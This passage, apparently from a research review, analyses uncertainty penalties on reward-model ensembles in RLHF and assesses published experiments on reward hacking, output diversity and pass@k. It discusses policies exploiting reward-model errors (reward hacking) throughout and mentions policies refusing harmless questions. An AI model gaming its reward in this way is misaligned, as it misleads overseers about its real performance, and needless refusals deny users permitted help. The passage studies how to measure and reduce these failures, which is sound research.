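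### What the comparison needs

The two training runs should differ only in the penalty coefficient $\lambda$. They should share the KL coefficient, the prompts, the sampling temperature and the reward ensemble, because replacing one reward model with the average of five changes the policy even without a penalty. Since the unpenalized policy may start hacking its reward, researchers should examine its best checkpoint as well as its final one. They should also sample from the starting model.

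Studies of uncertainty penalties need to report quality and diversity together, because a penalty that lowers diversity may only have removed gibberish, and one that raises it may have let in bad answers. The clearest comparison is between model versions whose outputs are equal in quality.

Comparing how often policies produce rare answers also requires many samples. Suppose the unpenalized policy writes an excellent unusual toast once in 100 tries and the penalized policy does so once in 300. With ten answers to each of 100 prompts, the expected counts are about ten and three. Two policies that produce such toasts at the same rate would differ by that much about one time in eleven. With 200 answers per prompt, the expected counts are 200 and 67, which would be enough to tell the policies apart but would require judging 40,000 toasts across both policies.

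### Eight judges, some of them wrong

The closest published case is an experiment by GX-Chen and colleagues on ROSA, their method of giving credit to the best answer under each reward function. They trained Gemma 2B on the MATH competition problems with a panel of eight judges. Each judge gave 1 to a response that matched its own target answer and 0 to any other. Either six, three or one of the judges were correct, and the model had no information about which ones.

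ROSA was more robust to the wrong judges than ordinary training on the average score or either of two cautious rules, the minimum score and the mean minus one standard deviation. Models trained with ROSA on the noisy judges also had a higher pass@k on the 2025 AIME, a harder competition not used in training.

The arithmetic of the cautious rules put them at a disadvantage. The next table gives the score of a correct answer under each rule, and adds the variance rule that Coste and colleagues used. An answer that no judge accepts scores 0 under all four rules.

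| Correct judges | Mean | Minimum | Mean − standard deviation | Mean − 0.5 × variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 of 8 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.32 | 0.66 |
| 3 of 8 | 0.38 | 0 | −0.11 | 0.26 |
| 1 of 8 | 0.13 | 0 | −0.21 | 0.07 |

The minimum is 0 for every possible answer, because no answer can match both a right target and a wrong one. The reward then contains no information, and the model can't learn from it. The standard-deviation rule works when six judges are correct. When three or one are correct, it gives the correct answer a lower score than an answer that nobody accepts. If a share $p$ of the judges accept an answer, its score is

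$$p - \sqrt{p(1-p)}$$

which is positive only when $p$ is above one half. A policy trained on this rule would learn to avoid correct answers whenever most of the judges were wrong.

GX-Chen and colleagues credit the cautious rules to Coste and colleagues, whose own penalty was half the variance. With judges that give only 0 or 1, that penalty produces a score of $(p + p^2)/2$, where $p$ is the judges' average score. This always rises with $p$, so it ranks answers in the same order as the plain average, and training on it would probably have given results much like ordinary training. The experiment is therefore evidence against only two severe forms of pessimism and doesn't count against uncertainty penalties in general.

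ROSA's advantage over averaging also depends on whether the wrong judges make the same mistake. Suppose three judges are correct, five are wrong, and the policy can learn every judge's target. If the five wrong judges all accept the same wrong answer, a policy trained on the average score always gives that answer, while ROSA's best policy, with groups of eight, would give the correct answer 48% of the time. If they accept five different answers, averaging always selects the correct one, while ROSA's best policy gives it only 27% of the time. ROSA is therefore most useful when many judges share a mistake and at least one judge doesn't.

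The main limitation for the question of conventional output is that the judges' errors don't depend on how unusual an answer is. Each judge checks only whether the response matches that judge's target, so a standard solution and an ingenious one that reach the same number receive the same eight scores and the same penalty. The penalty can make the model wrong more often, but it doesn't favor the standard solution. The members of a learned ensemble, however, may disagree more on the ingenious solution because the training data contains little like it.

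The same paper includes a toy problem that would have suited a direct test. The policy chooses one of 128 numbers, so a researcher can read off its entire distribution. Six reward functions, with weights from 0.1 to 0.3, each favour a different number at some inputs. GX-Chen and colleagues tested ROSA and ordinary training on this problem, but no pessimistic rule. At an input where all six functions disagree, subtracting half the variance would lower the highest-scoring number from 0.3 to about 0.2 and the next from 0.2 to 0.12. The first number would still score highest, so the penalized policy would be no more or less diverse than one trained on the average. Subtracting a full standard deviation would make all six favoured numbers score below those that no function favours.

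### What pass@k measures

The AIME result uses pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts at a problem is correct, averaged over problems. To estimate it for one problem, researchers draw $n$ answers, count the $c$ correct ones and calculate

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

The fraction is the share of possible sets of $k$ answers that contain no correct one. If two of 16 answers are correct, pass@8 is 77%.

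Suppose one model solves every problem 30% of the time, while another solves 30% of the problems every time and never solves the rest. Both have a pass@1 of 30%, but the first has a pass@8 of 94% and the second has a pass@8 of 30%. With large $k$, pass@$k$ measures how many problems a model can solve at least occasionally, which researchers call coverage.

A model can have high coverage without varying its method. The model that succeeds 30% of the time might use the same textbook method on every attempt and make a mistake in 70% of them. A model that knew ten methods for each problem and a model that knew only one would both score 100% at every $k$ if they never made mistakes. Coverage doesn't measure novelty either, because it compares answers with an answer key rather than with the reference policy's usual output.

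Pass@k can detect the loss of a good rare answer when the usual answers are wrong. If one attempt in 50 finds the trick that a problem requires, pass@1 is 2% and pass@64 is 73%. A penalty that removed the trick would reduce both to zero. But most guests would accept a stock toast, and if stock toasts count as correct, a model that no longer produces the balance-sheet toast still gets full marks.

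One fix is to calculate pass@k separately for each kind of answer, as GX-Chen and colleagues did for each range of solution lengths in their earlier experiment. Calculating it for correct solutions that use an uncommon method would show whether a penalty removes them. The ordinary AIME score can't show this, and it is also coarse because the 2025 AIME has only 30 problems, each worth 3.3 percentage points.

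### An experiment that varied the KL coefficient instead

Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *Pessimism's Paradox*, argue that cautious early training, which is meant to protect against reward hacking, narrows a model's output and makes later hacking worse. In their account, a cautious model writes less varied answers, reward models disagree more about those answers, and further training exploits the disagreement.

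However, the experiment didn't include an uncertainty penalty. It used three versions of Qwen3-14B, trained using DPO with the KL coefficient $\beta$ set to 0.310, 1.000 or 2.379. A higher $\beta$ keeps the policy closer to the reference model. Each version was then trained further on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, to maximize the average score of three small reward models. The KL coefficient in this second stage was proportional to $\beta$, so models with a higher $\beta$ had a stronger KL penalty in both stages, and the experiment can't separate the effects of the two.

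The evidence that caution reduced diversity is very weak. Entropy after the first stage was between about 0.81 and 0.82 for all three models, although $\beta$ varied nearly eightfold. As printed, the entropy formula averages over the prompt's tokens rather than the answer's, so even a larger change might not have reflected the variety of answers. During the second stage, the least cautious model lost about 0.004 of entropy and the most cautious gained about 0.0025, the opposite of what we would expect if caution reduced diversity. Sahoo and colleagues name the average distance between responses as their measure of diversity but report no values for it.

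The theory doesn't fill the gap. Their proposition states that entropy never rises as $\beta$ increases, but their proof in the appendix concludes that it never falls. Neither is true in general. For the best policy under a KL penalty, with probabilities proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}\, e^{r/\beta}$, the derivative of entropy is

$$\frac{dH}{d\beta} = \frac{1}{\beta^2}\left[\operatorname{Cov}\big(r, \log \pi_{\text{ref}}\big) + \frac{\operatorname{Var}(r)}{\beta}\right]$$

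with the covariance and variance taken over the policy's own answers. The appendix leaves out the covariance term, which is zero if the reference policy gives every answer equally often. If high-reward answers are rare under the reference policy, the covariance is negative and can outweigh the variance. A stronger KL penalty then lowers entropy by pulling the policy back to a few common answers.

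The four-toast example shows both cases. Without an uncertainty penalty, the policy writes almost nothing but gibberish at $\beta = 0.1$, and entropy is 0.10. Entropy rises to 1.22 at $\beta = 0.5$, where gibberish is no longer so dominant, then falls to 0.96 at $\beta = 2$ as the policy concentrates on the stock toasts. An experiment with three values of $\beta$ could find either trend, depending on which values it used.

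The result on reward hacking also has problems. Sahoo and colleagues divide the proxy reward and the true accuracy each by its starting value, subtract accuracy from reward, and add up the difference over the steps where it is positive. The totals are 31.1, 43.0 and 145.8 in order of increasing $\beta$. But the difference was negative for most of training, so by this definition the proxy had improved less than accuracy. For the least cautious model, the difference reached −3 million.

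The number is probably so large because this model got no problems right in its first evaluation. The calculation adds about $1.2 \times 10^{-7}$ to the starting value to avoid dividing by zero, and an accuracy of 36% divided by that constant is 3 million. If the starting accuracy was zero, the difference was hugely negative whenever the model answered anything correctly, so those steps added nothing to its hacking total. The low total would then be due to the starting value and wouldn't show that less caution made the model safer.

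The paper also reports a perfect rank correlation between $\beta$ and hacking as statistically significant, but three values have only six possible orders, so a perfect increasing order would arise by chance one time in six.

The most cautious policy's answers were slightly closer to the centre of the reward models' training data than the least cautious policy's, with a cosine distance of 0.163 against 0.175. Yet scores for each answer varied more between reward models, with an average standard deviation of 2.09 against 1.80. If larger experiments confirmed this, an uncertainty penalty would not always favour answers that resemble the training data. But the comparison involves only three policies, and distance from the centre of a large chat dataset is a crude measure of how familiar a mathematics answer is.

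### What the penalty papers measured

Papers that introduced or tested cautious rewards offer more relevant comparisons. The next table shows how six of them measured quality and which of their results come closest to measuring diversity or novelty.

| Source | Quality | Closest to diversity or novelty | Same reward models with and without the penalty? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coste and colleagues | Gold score, win rate | KL divergence, ensemble variance | Yes |
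| Eisenstein and colleagues | Win rate, judge's score | Share of answers with lists, length, copied text | Yes |
| Zhai and colleagues (UP-RLHF) | Gold score | KL divergence, ensemble uncertainty | In one of two comparisons |
| Xu, Kang and colleagues (PET) | Win rate | KL divergence | No, the caution is part of the reward model |
| Dai and colleagues (BSPO) | Gold score, win rate | Unsupported tokens per response, KL divergence | Yes |
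| Sun and colleagues (PURM) | Win rate | Printed examples | Yes |

KL divergence and unsupported tokens are evidence about novelty, not about how much a policy's answers to the same prompt differ.

### Evidence on novelty

On Reddit summaries, UP-RLHF got a higher gold score than the ordinary run while staying closer to the starting model. But UP-RLHF used an ensemble of small add-ons as its reward model, while the ordinary run used a single, fully fine-tuned one. Some of the difference may come from the ensemble rather than the penalty, so the result is not clear evidence that the penalty reduces novelty without reducing quality. When Zhai and colleagues held the ensemble fixed, they reported reward and uncertainty.

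They also found that the way an ensemble is built can change which answers a penalty discourages. The uncertainty of a plain LoRA ensemble rose quickly as the policy moved from 0 to 50 nats away from the starting model, which made it hard to use for telling good answers from those of overoptimized policies, roughly 50 to 100 nats away. Uncertainty rose more gradually when an added training term made the members' weights less alike. A penalty based on the plain ensemble would therefore discourage moderately unusual good answers almost as strongly as ones that exploit the reward model, while a penalty based on the more varied ensemble should discourage those good answers less.

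In the PET experiments, the pessimistic policy stayed closer to the reference than the ordinary policy did when neither had a KL penalty and the ordinary policy hacked its reward. When both had a KL penalty, the pessimistic policy moved slightly further from the reference than the ordinary one. So in these runs, pessimism reduced the distance only where the ordinary policy was producing bad text.

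Dai and colleagues come closest to measuring novelty against the preference data, because they report both gold scores and the number of unsupported tokens. The number of unsupported tokens rose under traditional methods and stayed low under BSPO. BSPO is designed to keep this count low, so the result isn't evidence that an ensemble penalty would have the same effect. The count is also per response, so longer answers tend to have more unsupported tokens even if their wording is no more unusual. Policies that hack their rewards often write longer answers, which could account for part of the rise.

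These results support the claim about novelty only when an unpenalized policy would hack its reward. In that case, a policy with an uncertainty penalty stays closer to familiar text, and much of the unfamiliar text it avoids is bad. The PET comparison with a KL penalty shows no sign of a similar effect when hacking is already under control.

### Evidence on diversity

Sun and colleagues came close to measuring diversity directly. They varied the penalty coefficient while keeping the reward model fixed, and the policy failed to explore under the largest coefficient, as critics of penalties would expect. But they measured exploration by performance, so their results don't show whether the policy repeated a few safe answers or wrote many different bad ones.

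Their printed examples, however, suggest that a moderate penalty could make answers more varied. In two cases, a policy trained on an ordinary reward model refused to answer a harmless question, while the policy trained on PURM answered normally. Refusals tend to resemble each other, so if the ordinary policy refused often, the penalty would have made answers more varied as well as more helpful. Two examples selected to illustrate reward hacking can't establish how often each policy refused, but measuring the share of harmless questions each one refused would be a simple check.

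Eisenstein and colleagues measured the spread of lists across many answers, but in policies trained without a penalty on disagreement. Their figures therefore don't show whether a penalty would have kept formats more varied.

### Evidence on good rare answers

Coste and colleagues print an example that resembles the loss of a good rare answer. They asked eight systems, which combined four ways of scoring with best-of-n sampling or PPO, for the closest airport to Seattle, and printed one answer from each. Seven named Seattle-Tacoma International Airport. The eighth, from a PPO policy trained on the average score of an ensemble with no penalty, named Boeing Field. Boeing Field is closer to the centre of Seattle, but the answer wrongly placed it 35 miles away. The PPO policies trained on the minimum score and on the variance rule both named Seattle-Tacoma.

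With only one answer per system, any difference could easily be a coincidence, but data like Coste and colleagues' would allow a proper test. They drew 12,500 answers to each of 1,000 prompts for their best-of-n experiments and scored them with both the proxy reward models and the gold model. A researcher could divide each prompt's answers into 195 groups of 64 and pick a winner from each group twice, once by the average score and once with the variance penalty. Both picks would come from the same groups, so any difference between the two sets of winners would be due to the penalty.

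The gold scores would show whether the winners had become better. A count of functionally different answers among the winners would show whether they had become more alike, and the winners' distance from the most common answers in the pool would show whether they had become more conventional. For Seattle, the researcher could count how often Boeing Field won under each rule. The test wouldn't cover the feedback loop of reinforcement learning, in which the policy stops producing answers that no longer win. To test that, somebody would have to train the same policy with several values of $\lambda$ and draw a few hundred answers per prompt from each version.
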